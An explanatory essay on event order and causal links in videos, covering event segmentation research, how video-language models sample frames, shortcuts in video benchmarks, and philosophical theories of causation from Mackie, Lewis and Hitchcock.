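# Temporal Order and Causal Chains in Video Understanding

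## Event order and causal links in a video

Anyone who follows a video learns at least the order of events and which events caused which others. These are different kinds of knowledge, but they overlap heavily because causes come before their effects. A viewer who knows the order can often guess the causes, and vice versa. Psychologists have studied both kinds of knowledge in people who read stories and watch films. AI researchers now test for both in video-language models, which take video and text as input and answer in text.

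A short invented clip shows the difference between event order and causal links. A man turns on a kitchen tap and walks off, leaving it running. A phone rings in another room and nobody picks it up. The sink overflows. The man comes back with a tray, slips on the wet floor and drops the tray. In this example, the phone affects nothing, because the man doesn't hear it and would have come back at the same moment anyway.

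These five events form ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2). In every pair one event comes before the other, but only six pairs are also causal.

| Relation | Pairs, earlier event first | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causal link | tap–overflow, overflow–slip, slip–drop | 3 |
| Causal only through the chain | tap–slip, tap–drop, overflow–drop | 3 |
| Order only | tap–phone, phone–overflow, phone–slip, phone–drop | 4 |

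Five events can occur in 5! = 120 different orders. Someone who knows only the causal links between them can rule out all but five. The tap, the overflow, the slip and the drop must happen in that order, but the phone can come first, last or in any of the three gaps between them. Causal knowledge alone isn't enough to determine which of the five orders is correct.

Knowing the order of events, by contrast, does not reveal the causal links between them. A person who has memorised the exact sequence knows that the phone rang second but cannot tell from the sequence that the call was irrelevant. Each of the ten earlier–later pairs might or might not have a direct causal link, so the same order is compatible with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 causal diagrams.

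The overlap makes it hard to test the two separately. Suppose a person who has never seen the clip but knows how sinks and wet floors behave is asked which event came first in each of the ten pairs. That person would get the six causal pairs right and could guess at random on the four with the phone, for an expected score of eight out of ten.

Here, an *event* is an action or change of state that viewers pick out as one unit of a video or story. *Chronological order* is the order in which events happened in the world of the video, and *presentation order* is the order in which the video shows them. An editor who opened on the man sprawled beside his tray and then cut back to the tap would change the presentation order but not the chronological order.

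A *causal link* holds between two events when the earlier one helped to bring about the later. The earlier event need not be enough on its own; the overflow helped to make the man slip, but he also had to walk in. The usual test is whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one, though this test has difficulties. A *causal chain* is a sequence in which each event has a causal link to the next, as with tap, overflow, slip and drop. An event can also have several causes or effects. If the man had just changed into smooth-soled slippers, the slip would have two causes, and if water dripped into the flat below, the overflow would have two effects. A *causal network* is a graph that can represent such cases, with events as points and causal links as arrows. The phone would be a point with no arrows. Counting the three indirect pairs in the table as causal assumes that a cause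 of a cause is itself a cause, which some philosophers doubt.

### What "before" guarantees

The relation "before" has three formal properties. No event comes before itself. Two events cannot each come before the other, so if the tap came before the overflow, the overflow did not come before the tap. The relation is also *transitive*, which means that if A comes before B and B before C, A comes before C. The second property follows from the other two, because if A came before B and B before A, transitivity would put A before itself.

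Because temporal order is transitive, four facts about consecutive events (tap before phone, phone before overflow, overflow before slip, slip before drop) are enough to learn the order of all ten pairs. Transitivity also makes it possible to detect some mistakes without the video. For example, a model's answers are contradictory if they put the tap before the phone and the phone before the overflow, but not the tap before the overflow.

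Events take time and can overlap. The tap, for example, is still running when the phone rings. In the counts above, "before" compares when events start. In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen published a finer scheme that distinguishes 13 ways two stretches of time can relate, including overlapping, meeting end to end, and one falling inside the other. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of video models, uses all 13 and puts questions about which event caused an effect in a separate category.

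If every cause precedes its effect, nothing causes itself, and two events cannot each cause the other. Requiring the cause to start first is safe for filmed kitchen accidents, although philosophers have discussed causes that are simultaneous with their effects. Temporal order is also transitive, but direct causation need not be, because it holds for only some of the pairs of events that are ordered in time. For example, a running tap may directly cause an overflow, and the overflow may directly cause a slip, but the tap causes the slip only indirectly.

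There are twenty ways to name one of the five events as the cause of another. The order of events rules out ten of them, but it cannot show which of the other ten are correct. Choosing the nearest earlier event does not solve this. That rule gives the right cause for the slip and the dropped tray, but it wrongly gives the phone call as the cause of the sink overflowing, because the call was the last event before it.

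### How people divide a scene into events

The count of ten pairs assumes five events, but the world isn't already divided into events. *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) defines an event as a stretch of time at some location that is "perceived by an observer to have a beginning and an end", so what counts as an event depends partly on who is watching. In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson measured where people perceive these boundaries by having participants watch films of everyday activity, such as a man filling out a questionnaire, and press a button whenever they judged that one event had given way to the next. Viewers agree well with one another on this task, and the same person tends to mark similar places on a second viewing. People can also mark the largest or the smallest units they find meaningful. The boundaries of large units tend to fall close to those of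 small ones, so small events nest inside large ones.

To explain why viewers perceive event boundaries where they do, Zacks and colleagues propose that viewers keep a mental model of what is happening now and use it to predict what comes next. While a man scrapes plates one after another, the predictions are correct. After the last plate they fail, the viewer updates the model, and the moment feels like a boundary.

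That account now has competitors. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) compared prediction error with prediction uncertainty, which is how unsure a viewer is about what comes next, whether or not the guess turns out wrong. They scanned 45 people watching four videos of everyday activities and found that each type of boundary was accompanied by its own shifts in brain activity. In *Prediction error is out of context*, Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) argue that stable surroundings do more than prediction error to divide up memory. In *More than a moment*, Yates, Sherman and Yousif (2023) note that the field has no agreed definition of an event, even though viewers segment consistently. One family of theories they review treats events as inferences about causal structure, with a boundary wherever the viewer infers that different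 causes have taken over. If those theories are right, a viewer who cuts the clip into five events has already used some causal knowledge.

In the running tap example, the number of events and pairs depends on how finely the video is divided. The fine-grained events in the videos that Nguyen and colleagues used lasted 21.4 seconds on average. A slip and a dropped tray are very short by comparison, and many viewers might see them as a single fall. That would leave four events and six pairs, three of them only temporal. Ten finer events would make 45 pairs. A score for getting pairs right therefore means little until someone has fixed the list of events.

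### What a video-language model receives

A video-language model usually works from still frames. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The model takes two frames per second, up to 128 frames in most of its training and 384 in a final stage for longer inputs. A vision encoder turns each frame into numerical features, a connector condenses these into visual tokens, and a language model reads the tokens together with the text of the question. At two frames per second, 128 frames cover 64 seconds. If a video is longer, the system spaces the 128 frames evenly across it, or about one every 4.7 seconds for a ten-minute video.

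A slip can take less than a second, so in a long video it may well happen between two of the frames the model receives. If one frame shows a man holding a tray and the next shows him on the floor, the model has to infer the slip in order to report it.

Sampling more frames per second helps up to a point. When Li and colleagues raised the rate on their short clips from one frame per second to five, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rose from 48.2% to 56.2%. At ten frames per second it fell to 49.7%. Google's documented default for its Gemini models is one frame per second, though several newer ones have an "agentic" mode in which the model chooses which parts of the video and transcript to load, and at what frame rate.

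Models often also receive times as text. The system in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) puts a text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each piece of video. These timestamps give playback time, so they record presentation order. In the version of the clip that opens with the man on the floor, the slip would have an earlier timestamp than the tap, and the model would have to work out the chronological order from the content.

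If a video has subtitles, they can be given to the model as additional text, and they can provide much of the information it needs to answer questions. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) reports that on VideoMME, a widely used general test of video understanding, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 61.56% of the subtitled questions correctly from the transcript alone. It scored 63.13% with 256 frames and no subtitles.

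### Test questions and shortcuts

Most tests of these models use one of two formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from a short list of options, so marking is trivial and the score from guessing is known (25% with four options). With open answers, the model writes its own reply, which is harder to guess but also harder to mark, because a person or another model has to compare it with a reference answer.

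A test might ask why the man slipped and offer the options "the floor was wet", "the phone rang", "he was dancing" and "someone pushed him". Most people would pick the first option without watching the video. This is a *shortcut*, a way to get the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The standard check is a *text-only baseline*, the score of a model that gets the question, and perhaps the subtitles, but no video frames. Asking whether the phone rang before or after the sink overflowed is much safer, because general knowledge can't answer it. Causal questions are more prone to shortcuts than questions about unrelated events, because a good causal answer is usually also a plausible one.

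Models can score well above chance on popular video tests using only the text. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models only the questions and options from VideoMME, where guessing yields 25%. GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. The wording of some questions reveals the answer (a cookie "becomes more colorful" after decoration). Some questions need only general knowledge, and some can be answered by elimination, as when the other places to pour cooking oil are the sink, the floor and the counter. In a fourth group, the model makes up a likely video and happens to answer correctly.

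Their headline claim that 40–60% of questions on such tests can be answered from text is somewhat too strong, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knew some answers and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, a score of 58.2% would mean it knew about 44% of the answers. That is still a lot for a test whose designers had already removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video.

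*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks (standard test sets). On 35 of them, a method without the video scored within five percentage points of a model with it, or higher. These methods used the options alone, the questions with their options, or the answers to other questions in the same set. Some of the 35 may not be answerable without the video, since on a very hard test the model with the video may also be close to guessing.

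Open questions remove the help that models get from seeing candidate answers in multiple-choice options. *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests six models on very brief events, reports text-only accuracy of 1.31% to 11.01% on its open questions and higher accuracy on multiple choice.

An average score can hide which questions a model can answer without the video. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test on videos of dementia care, one model without any frames answered every clinical safety question correctly because medical knowledge was enough. It scored 50%, which is chance, on two-choice questions about whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately. *DataVista* (2026) shows a similar split for videos that present data. Adding frames to the question raised average accuracy by 32.0 points on basic chart reading, but by only 5.1 points on the level that covers narrative understanding.

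A text-only score at chance is reassuring only for the model that produced it. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, reports that Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% from text alone on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, and treats this as evidence that the questions give away very little about their answers. But Qwen3-8B is fairly small, and the VideoMME results suggest that a stronger model might do better.

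Shuffling the frames is a further check on whether a benchmark tests order. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues compared shuffled with ordered frames, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy after shuffling. Much of what these benchmarks test therefore doesn't depend on the order of the frames, but some of it may still concern the order of events. Some shuffled frames of the kitchen still show a dry floor and others a wet one, and anyone who knows how taps work can put them back in sequence.

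To prevent models from answering based on objects and background alone, Li and colleagues use pairs of videos that share both but differ in timing, and ask questions whose correct answer flips from one video to the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing achieves one time in sixteen. GPT-5 scored 46.3% with the frames in order, 3.0% with the frames shuffled and 1.5% with no frames. The last score is below chance because a model that cannot see the videos has no basis for changing its answer between them.

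It would be easy to make such a pair for order from the running tap example by filming a second version in which the phone rings before the man touches the tap. A pair for cause takes more care because a causal link has to change while the order stays the same. For example, the man could slip on a toy in a dry part of the kitchen, with all five events in their original order.

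## Necessity: would the later event have happened anyway?

Removing the phone call from the kitchen clip would change nothing else, but without the running tap, the floor would stay dry and the man would carry his tray in safely.

Imagining an event away like this is the counterfactual test for a causal link, and it has three steps:

1. Hold the circumstances fixed. They include everything that had happened before the earlier event and the way that water, floors and people normally behave.
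2. Remove the earlier event, changing as little else as possible.
3. Let the scene run on from there and ask whether the later event still occurs.

If the later event doesn't occur, the earlier one was *necessary in the circumstances*. A burst pipe or a spilled bucket can also wet a floor, but the running tap was necessary in these circumstances because nothing else was about to wet that floor that afternoon. The third step includes removing everything that depended on the earlier event, so if the running tap is removed, the water it left on the floor has to be removed too.

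The two events must also be distinct. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who says "Hello" loudly. The person couldn't have said "Hello" loudly without saying "Hello", but one didn't cause the other because they are the same greeting. Likewise, a viewer who sees the slip and the dropped tray as a single fall can't ask whether one caused the other.

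### Mackie and Lewis

David Hume stated the idea in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Psychologists who study stories took the test from a later philosopher, J. L. Mackie, and *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts* (Fletcher and Bloom, 1988) credits him for it. Mackie proposed in 1974 that people will say X caused Y when, and only when, X was "both necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to Y" (quoted in Ennis, *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*). According to a set of teaching notes, *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he meant this as an account of people's idea of causation. He gave a separate account, based on regularities, of what causation is in the world.

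David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) uses the same test in a theory of causation itself. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. An event e *depends causally* on a distinct event c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. When both events did occur, the first condition is automatically true because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so we only need to check the second condition, which is the three-step test.

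Mackie and Lewis disagree about how much the test settles. For Mackie, calling something a cause means saying that it was necessary and causally prior. For Lewis, causal dependence is enough for causation but isn't required, because c also causes e when a chain of dependences leads from c to e. Mackie lists priority as a separate condition, while Lewis tries to derive the direction of causation from the rules for judging counterfactuals. Lewis also treats counterfactuals as true or false, if sometimes vague, whereas Mackie thought that a person who asserts one is really offering an argument, with general laws and known facts among its premises. These differences don't change the verdict on the tap, but they matter in harder cases.

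The test is also called "logical necessity", which is misleading. Tom Trabasso, a psychologist who studied how readers connect the events of a story, used the phrase in the title of a 1989 paper. He and his co-authors meant the counterfactual test, applied within the circumstances of the story, not that the effect follows from the cause by logic alone. A story can describe a tap running all day into a blocked sink without the water ever reaching the rim, and it would not contradict itself. Hume's examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* retells, include bread that fails to nourish. Collins, Hall and Paul make the same point in *Counterfactuals and Causation* when they say that striking a glass does not logically entail its shattering, even when the glass does shatter.

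### Four kinds of causal link

Story researchers sort causal links into four kinds. In the examples below, each from a different imaginary clip, the last column applies the test.

| Kind of link | How the earlier event contributes | Clip | Without the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | It changes an object or a body by physical means | A ball hits a vase and the vase falls | The vase stays on its shelf |
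| Motivational | It gives someone a goal, and the person acts on it | A boy decides he wants the biscuits on the top shelf and drags a chair over | The chair stays where it was |
| Psychological | It produces a feeling, thought or other reaction that isn't a step towards a goal | A girl sees a spider and takes fright | The girl stays calm |
| Enabling | It makes a later event possible without bringing it about | A man unlocks a bicycle and rides away on it | The bicycle stays chained up |

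All four pass, so Fletcher and Bloom count them all as causal. The motivational and psychological links are especially difficult in video because one of the two events happens in somebody's mind. A camera can film the boy dragging the chair but not his decision to get the biscuits.

Unlike the other links, the enabling link doesn't fit the ordinary use of "cause". Most people would say that the ball caused the vase to fall, but "unlocking the bicycle caused him to ride it" sounds wrong. One of the stories that Fletcher and Bloom analysed has an even stranger case, in which a farmer asks his cat to scratch the dog and the cat refuses. Their diagram has a causal link from the request to the refusal, and the link passes the necessity test, since the cat could not have refused a request that nobody made. Still, hardly anyone would say that the farmer caused the cat to refuse.

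### Sufficiency

The usual explanation for this hesitation is that enabling events are necessary but not sufficient. *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000) calls one story event sufficient for another if the second is likely to follow in the circumstances of the story. In its example, Jimmy opens the door and walks through the doorway. Opening the door was necessary for walking through it, and walking through it was sufficient for being outside the room. Walking through was also necessary for slamming the door behind him, but it was not sufficient, because he could have done many other things instead.

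They regard a link as strongest when it has both necessity and sufficiency. This fits the finding by Tapiero, van den Broek and Quintana (2002), in *The Mental Representation of Narrative Texts as Networks*, that both properties affected how strong the four kinds of link seemed to readers.

This is a loose, probabilistic notion of sufficiency. Mackie considered a stricter one, on which x is sufficient for y if x would not have occurred had y not been going to occur. He rejected it as a requirement on causes, using the example of a candy machine that never delivers a bar without a coin but sometimes, at random, fails to deliver one with a coin. When a bar does drop, the coin caused it, even though the coin did not guarantee it.

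A cause is rarely enough by itself to produce its effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit would not have caused the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, but other sets, such as one with an overturned oil stove, would also have been enough. Mackie calls such a part an *inus condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

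Whether an event was "enough" for a later one to happen depends on how much we count as already in place. Unlocking a bicycle is very nearly enough for a man to ride away if the clip shows him in a helmet, late for work and hurrying to the bicycle, but not if he is unlocking it only to clean it. The boundary between enabling links and other links is therefore not sharp, and two careful people could classify the same pair of events differently.

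Insufficiency may also not be what makes people hesitate. Lauer and Nadathur (2018), in *Sufficiency causatives*, argue that the English verb "cause" asserts necessity and that "make" asserts sufficiency. If they are right, insufficiency explains why nobody would say that the unlocked bicycle made the man ride it, but not why people are reluctant to use "cause". Perhaps they are reluctant because unlocking a bicycle is too ordinary to mention.

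Enabling links are too common in stories to leave out. Van den Broek and colleagues had 30 students read a story and write the next sentence at 16 points in it, which gave 480 sentences. Two judges found that 409 of these were causal consequences of the sentence just before. They classed 221 of those as linked by necessity alone, 181 by both necessity and sufficiency, and only 7 by sufficiency alone. A consequence that was bound to happen makes a dull next sentence. For example, readers who know that Jimmy has walked through the doorway learn little from being told that he is now outside the room.

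### Two effects of one cause

A woman pulls the main switch in a workshop. The lamp goes dark at once, and the ceiling fan stops ten seconds later. The lamp going dark did not stop the fan, but someone who applies the test carelessly could conclude that it did. They would reason that if the lamp had stayed lit, the woman must not have pulled the switch, so the fan would still be turning.

The mistake is to reason back from a missing effect to a missing cause, which philosophers call *backtracking*. Lewis replies that the first step is false. If the lamp had stayed lit, the woman would still have pulled the switch, and something odd would have happened to the lamp. Similarly, he argues, if a barometer had shown a higher reading, we should conclude that it was faulty, not that the air pressure was different. Because the woman would still have pulled the switch, the fan would have stopped even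 if the lamp had stayed lit, so the test gives the right answer after all.

Mackie's reply relies on causal priority. The switch is causally prior to both the lamp and the fan, but neither of those is causally prior to the other. This also gives the right answer, but Mackie still has to explain what causal priority is. It can't just be chronological order. As Lewis points out, requiring causes to come first doesn't help here, because the lamp went dark before the fan stopped.

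Lewis's ban on backtracking rests on his claim that the closest world without some event matches ours until just before that event, then departs from it through a small, local breach of natural law. Adam Elga objected in 2000 that an equally small breach can yield a world with a different past and exactly our future. Collins and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the theory. It's much less serious for anyone writing questions about a video, who can tell the viewer to keep everything before the lamp as it was. As a general definition, that instruction would rule out backward causation by stipulation, but questions about workshop videos don't need to allow for it.

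### A backup that wasn't needed

A girl throws a snowball that knocks the hat off a snowman. Her brother is about to throw one too, but he drops his when he sees hers in the air. If she hadn't thrown, he would have, and the hat would have come off anyway. By the test, her throw didn't cause the hat to come off, which is clearly wrong. Cases like this, in which one cause acts and so keeps a backup from acting, are called *preemption*.

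Lewis replies by looking at an event in between, such as the girl's snowball halfway to the hat. That snowball would not have been in the air without her throw. If it had vanished at that point, the hat would have stayed on, because her brother had already dropped his snowball. Each step passes the test, so a chain connects the throw to the hat coming off, and Lewis takes such a chain to be enough for causation.

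In 1965 Mackie discussed two criminals whose boss would have sent others if they had not committed the crime. He conceded that their actions weren't necessary in the circumstances, but argued that the actions still counted as the cause because they belonged to the only complete set of sufficient conditions that was actually present. The brother's set was also incomplete, because it lacked a throw. By 1974 Mackie held instead that a cause must be necessary for the effect's coming about *as it came about*. The hat might have come off without the girl's throw, but not in that way.

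A small change to the clip makes things worse for Lewis. Suppose the brother throws as well, a moment after his sister, and his snowball flies through the space where the hat had been. Now there is no suitable event in between. If her snowball had vanished in mid-air, his would have knocked the hat off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and several attempts to deal with it:

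- One could say that a hat coming off a moment later would have been a different event, so this one did depend on the girl's throw. Lewis himself rejected this general approach because it creates too many causes. If a big dinner makes a poison work more slowly, the dinner would become a cause of the victim's death.
- In 1986 Lewis suggested comparing the clip with one in which the brother is absent. What happens between the girl's throw and the hat is the same in both, and without the brother the hat does depend on the throw.
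- In 2000 he switched to asking whether small changes in one event would change when or how the other occurs. A slightly harder throw by the girl would change how the hat comes off, whereas a slightly harder throw by her brother would change nothing.

Jonathan Bennett gave a counterexample to the last proposal. December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when the fire happens, but people wouldn't normally say it caused the fire.

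None of these repairs is fully convincing, but the judgement they are meant to capture is not in doubt. The girl knocked the hat off, even though it would have come off without her. A viewer who understands the clip should accept both facts, so the answer to "would it have happened anyway?" doesn't always show what caused what.

### Two causes, each enough alone

In *overdetermination*, two causes are both present and each would have been enough alone. In Mackie's 1965 example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment that a tramp throws a burning cigarette end into the same spot, and the barn burns down. The barn would still have burned if either had been missing, so neither passes the necessity test and the fire seems to have no cause at all.

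This is less obviously a mistake than in the snowball case. Mackie thought people would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, and that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer here. In his later book, he held that neither was a cause but that the combination was. The teaching notes on that book raise doubts about whether a combination of two events is itself an event. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Ennis uses overdetermination to attack Mackie's claim that whatever causes an event must have been necessary for it.

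Removing events in groups works for the barn but not for the snowball clip in which both children throw. This test finds the smallest group of events whose removal would have prevented the outcome and counts every member as a cause. The barn would not have burned if both the lightning and the cigarette had been removed, so both count. In the snowball clip, the group is the girl's throw and her brother's, so the test counts his throw as a cause even though his snowball didn't hit the hat. The two cases are identical in which removals would have saved the barn or the hat, so to tell them apart a viewer has to see whose snowball hit the hat.

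### Gravity, floors and grandmothers

The man in the kitchen would not have slipped without gravity, or without a floor. Both pass the necessity test, but neither is the answer people want when they ask why he slipped.

Gravity and the floor are easy to exclude from a list of events because they are standing conditions that don't change during the clip. But the problem remains, since many background conditions began with an event, as the floor did when builders laid it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a president shot by an assassin. The president would not have died that way if his grandmother had never given birth to his mother, but nobody calls that birth a cause of his death. Failures to act are just as plentiful. If a gardener neglects to water some flowers and they die, the Queen could also have saved them by watering them.

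Lewis accepts all of these as causes. People pick out the abnormal ones, or those they can control or want to blame someone for, but he thinks how people choose among causes is separate from what causation is. His position is consistent, but it would give every event in a video an endless list of causes.

Mackie's solution is more useful for writing questions. He says that every causal question is asked relative to a *causal field*, a range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. Whatever is present throughout the field can't be the cause. If the question is why the man slipped this time and not on the other days he crossed his kitchen, gravity and the floor can't be the cause, because they were there every day, but the water can. Mackie admits that the choice of field is largely arbitrary, and it can change the answer. Suppose the man was wearing smooth-soled slippers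 and three other people had just crossed the same wet floor without falling. The water made the difference between this crossing and his own on dry days, while the slippers made the difference between him and the other three people. Both pass the necessity test, so a question about "the" cause of the slip has no single right answer unless it specifies the comparison.

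## Transitivity: is a cause of a cause a cause?

The relation "before" is transitive, but counterfactual dependence isn't. In the clip where the girl throws her snowball and her brother drops his, the loss of the hat depends on her snowball being in mid-air, and that depends on her throw. But the loss doesn't depend on her throw.

The two links don't combine into one because checking them means imagining two different scenes. In the first, the girl doesn't throw, so her brother does. In the second, her snowball vanishes halfway to the hat, but everything up to that moment stays as it was, so his snowball is already on the ground. What happens to the hat depends on her snowball only because her brother has given up, and he gave up only because she threw.

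### Lewis's chains

Lewis makes causation transitive by defining one event as a cause of another if and only if a chain of causal dependences leads from the first to the second. Causation then relates to dependence as "ancestor" relates to "parent". A parent's parent is an ancestor but not a parent.

He wanted this because of preemption cases such as the snowball clip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the definition also fits how historians work. They trace an important event back through a series of causes and hold the first one responsible.

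In most chains, the indirect pairs are causal even without assuming transitivity. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, calls a case of causation "ordinary" if each event depends on the one before it and the last also depends on the first. The kitchen clip is ordinary in this sense. All three of its indirect pairs pass the necessity test on their own, so they count as causal whether or not causation is transitive.

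### The boulder

The best-known case against transitivity comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it and ducks, the boulder passes just overhead, and the hiker survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder hadn't fallen, and would not have survived without ducking. By Lewis's definition, the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive, which hardly anyone would accept.

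Hitchcock analyses the case with *structural equations*, which show how each variable depends on others. F stands for the boulder falling, D for the hiker ducking and S for the hiker surviving. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

- F = 1. The boulder does fall.
- D = F. The hiker ducks if the boulder falls, and otherwise doesn't.
- S = max(1 − F, D). The hiker survives if the boulder doesn't fall or if the hiker ducks. (Hitchcock writes this as ¬F ∨ D, "not F or D".)

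In each of these equations, the right-hand side determines the left, and not the reverse. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace that variable's equation with the new value and leave the other equations unchanged. Changing D therefore never changes F, so the method already includes the ban on backtracking.

| Scenario | F (fall) | D (duck) | S (survival) |
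|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The boulder doesn't fall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The boulder falls but the hiker stays upright | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the fall, the hiker doesn't duck, so the duck depends on the fall. If the boulder falls and the hiker doesn't duck, the hiker dies, so survival depends on the duck. But the hiker survives with or without the fall, since putting D = F into the last equation gives S = max(1 − F, F), which is 1 for either value of F. The fall creates a danger and also prompts the duck that averts it.

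### Active routes

Hitchcock gives up transitivity, so he needs another way to explain why the girl's throw counts as a cause. He draws an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second depends directly on the first. A *route* is a path that follows the arrows. He tests a route by changing the variable at its start while keeping the actual values of all variables that lie only on other routes between the same two endpoints. If the variable at the end changes too, the route is *active*. One event causes another if at least one active route connects them.

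The snowball clip has the same structure as Hitchcock's own example of preemption, in which a supervisor is ready to shoot if a trainee assassin doesn't. Let G be the girl's throw, B her brother's throw and H the hat coming off. Then G = 1, B = 1 − G and H = max(G, B). One route runs straight from G to H, and another runs through B. Her brother didn't throw, so to test the direct route we hold B at 0. Setting G to 0 then makes H = 0, so the direct route is active: if neither child had thrown, the hat would have stayed on. This case is much easier to imagine than a snowball vanishing in mid-air, and the test doesn't rely on transitivity.

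The boulder example also has two routes from F to S, one direct and one through D. To test the direct route, we hold D at 1 and change F. S stays at 1, because a hiker who ducks when no boulder is coming survives too. To test the route through D, we just change F, because the direct route has no variables between F and S to hold fixed. S still doesn't change. Neither route is active, so the fall didn't cause the hiker to survive.

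The two graphs have the same arrangement of arrows and differ only in their equations. A causal network that records only events and arrows therefore isn't enough to determine whether an indirect cause is a real one.

Hitchcock discusses a weakness in his own method, which is that adding a variable can change the result. Suppose we add a variable X for the boulder being one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. The equations are now X = F, D = F and S = max(1 − X, D). If we hold X at 1 and remove the fall, the hiker doesn't duck and dies. The route through the duck is now active, so the method counts the fall as a cause of survival.

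This result depends on the possibility that the boulder never fell but is still flying at the hiker's head. Hitchcock replies that a model should leave out possibilities too far-fetched to take seriously. That is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the modeller's judgement. A film of the scene would show the boulder a metre from the hiker's head, so someone listing the film's events in fine detail would have an ordinary reason to include that event. Hitchcock points out that Lewis's later theory also depends on which possibilities people take seriously.

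### Keeping transitivity or giving it up

Lewis defended transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people confuse what a kind of event generally does with what a particular event did. Falling boulders are generally bad for hikers, but Lewis insisted that this one caused the hiker to survive, because it made the hiker duck.

Hitchcock answers that people's intuitions would then have to be strangely uneven. People easily see that the preempting shot is a cause, although the chain that Lewis needs there involves a bullet vanishing in flight. Yet they would have to miss the boulder's chain, in which every step is easy to see. This is a strong argument, because Lewis wanted transitivity mainly to match people's judgements about preemption.

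Some other counterexamples are easier for defenders of transitivity to explain. In one that Hitchcock discusses, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite caused him to press it with his left hand, and pressing it caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion. The philosopher L. A. Paul replies that these two steps don't form a chain, because the bite affected which hand he used, while the explosion depended only on his pressing the detonator at all. Cei Maslen makes a similar point using contrasts. If someone throws potassium salts into a fire and the flame turns purple and ignites something nearby, the salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, but the ignition depended on there being a flame rather than none.

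Video annotators can run into this problem. The single label "He presses the button with his left hand" combines two facts, that he presses the button and that he uses his left hand, which have different causes and effects. Separating them removes the false chain. This doesn't help with the boulder example, because both links involve the same fact, that the person ducked.

One could instead question the link from ducking to survival. Ducking prevented the boulder from stopping the hiker's heart but did nothing itself to keep it beating. Philosophers call this *double prevention*. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall distinguishes two relations that are both called causation. One is counterfactual dependence, and the other is *production*, in which one event helps bring about another. He takes only production to be transitive. The hiker's survival depends on ducking but isn't produced by it,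 so the boulder case isn't a counterexample to the transitivity of production.

In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that double prevention isn't causation if the threat is stopped before it has begun preventing anything. The hiker ducks before the boulder has prevented anything, so on this view ducking doesn't seem to be a cause of the hiker's survival, and the case isn't a counterexample to transitivity. But then it's false that the hiker survived because of ducking, which is a serious drawback of the view.

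Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, gives the example of the Soviet Union putting missiles in Cuba. A crisis followed, and the Cold War stayed cold. People are inclined to say that peace lasted in spite of the missiles, not because of them, even if someone can trace a sequence of consequences from the missiles to the peace. Gallow still connects causation with tracing processes, but he doesn't count every sequence of consequences as a causal process. Which ones count depends on a prior distinction between default states of the world and departures from them.

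### Do people reason transitively?

These arguments rely heavily on what "people" would say. Johnson and Ahn (2015) tested this in *Causal networks or causal islands?* with short descriptions of everyday chains of three events, A, B and C. In one, Allison exercised for 20 minutes, became thirsty and drank a whole bottle of water. In another, Ned ate very spicy food, drank a lot of water and had to urinate. Participants rated how far A caused B, how far B caused C and how far A caused C.

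Participants gave high ratings to all three claims about Allison's chain. They also rated both links in Ned's chain highly, but gave a much lower rating to the claim that the spicy food caused him to urinate. Other chains differed in the same way. Participants agreed that Carl's studying caused his perfect test score by helping him learn the material. They accepted that a glass of wine made Brad fall asleep and that falling asleep led to a dream, but not that the wine caused the dream.

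Johnson and Ahn explain the difference by proposing that people store causal knowledge as separate mechanisms, or "causal islands", rather than as one large network in which anyone who knew both links could follow them from A to C. Exercise, thirst and drinking belong to one familiar mechanism, but sex causing pregnancy and pregnancy causing nausea are two separate ones, and participants were reluctant to say that sex causes nausea. A preliminary experiment had measured how strongly people thought of each chain as a single unit, and this measure predicted which chains they would treat as transitive.

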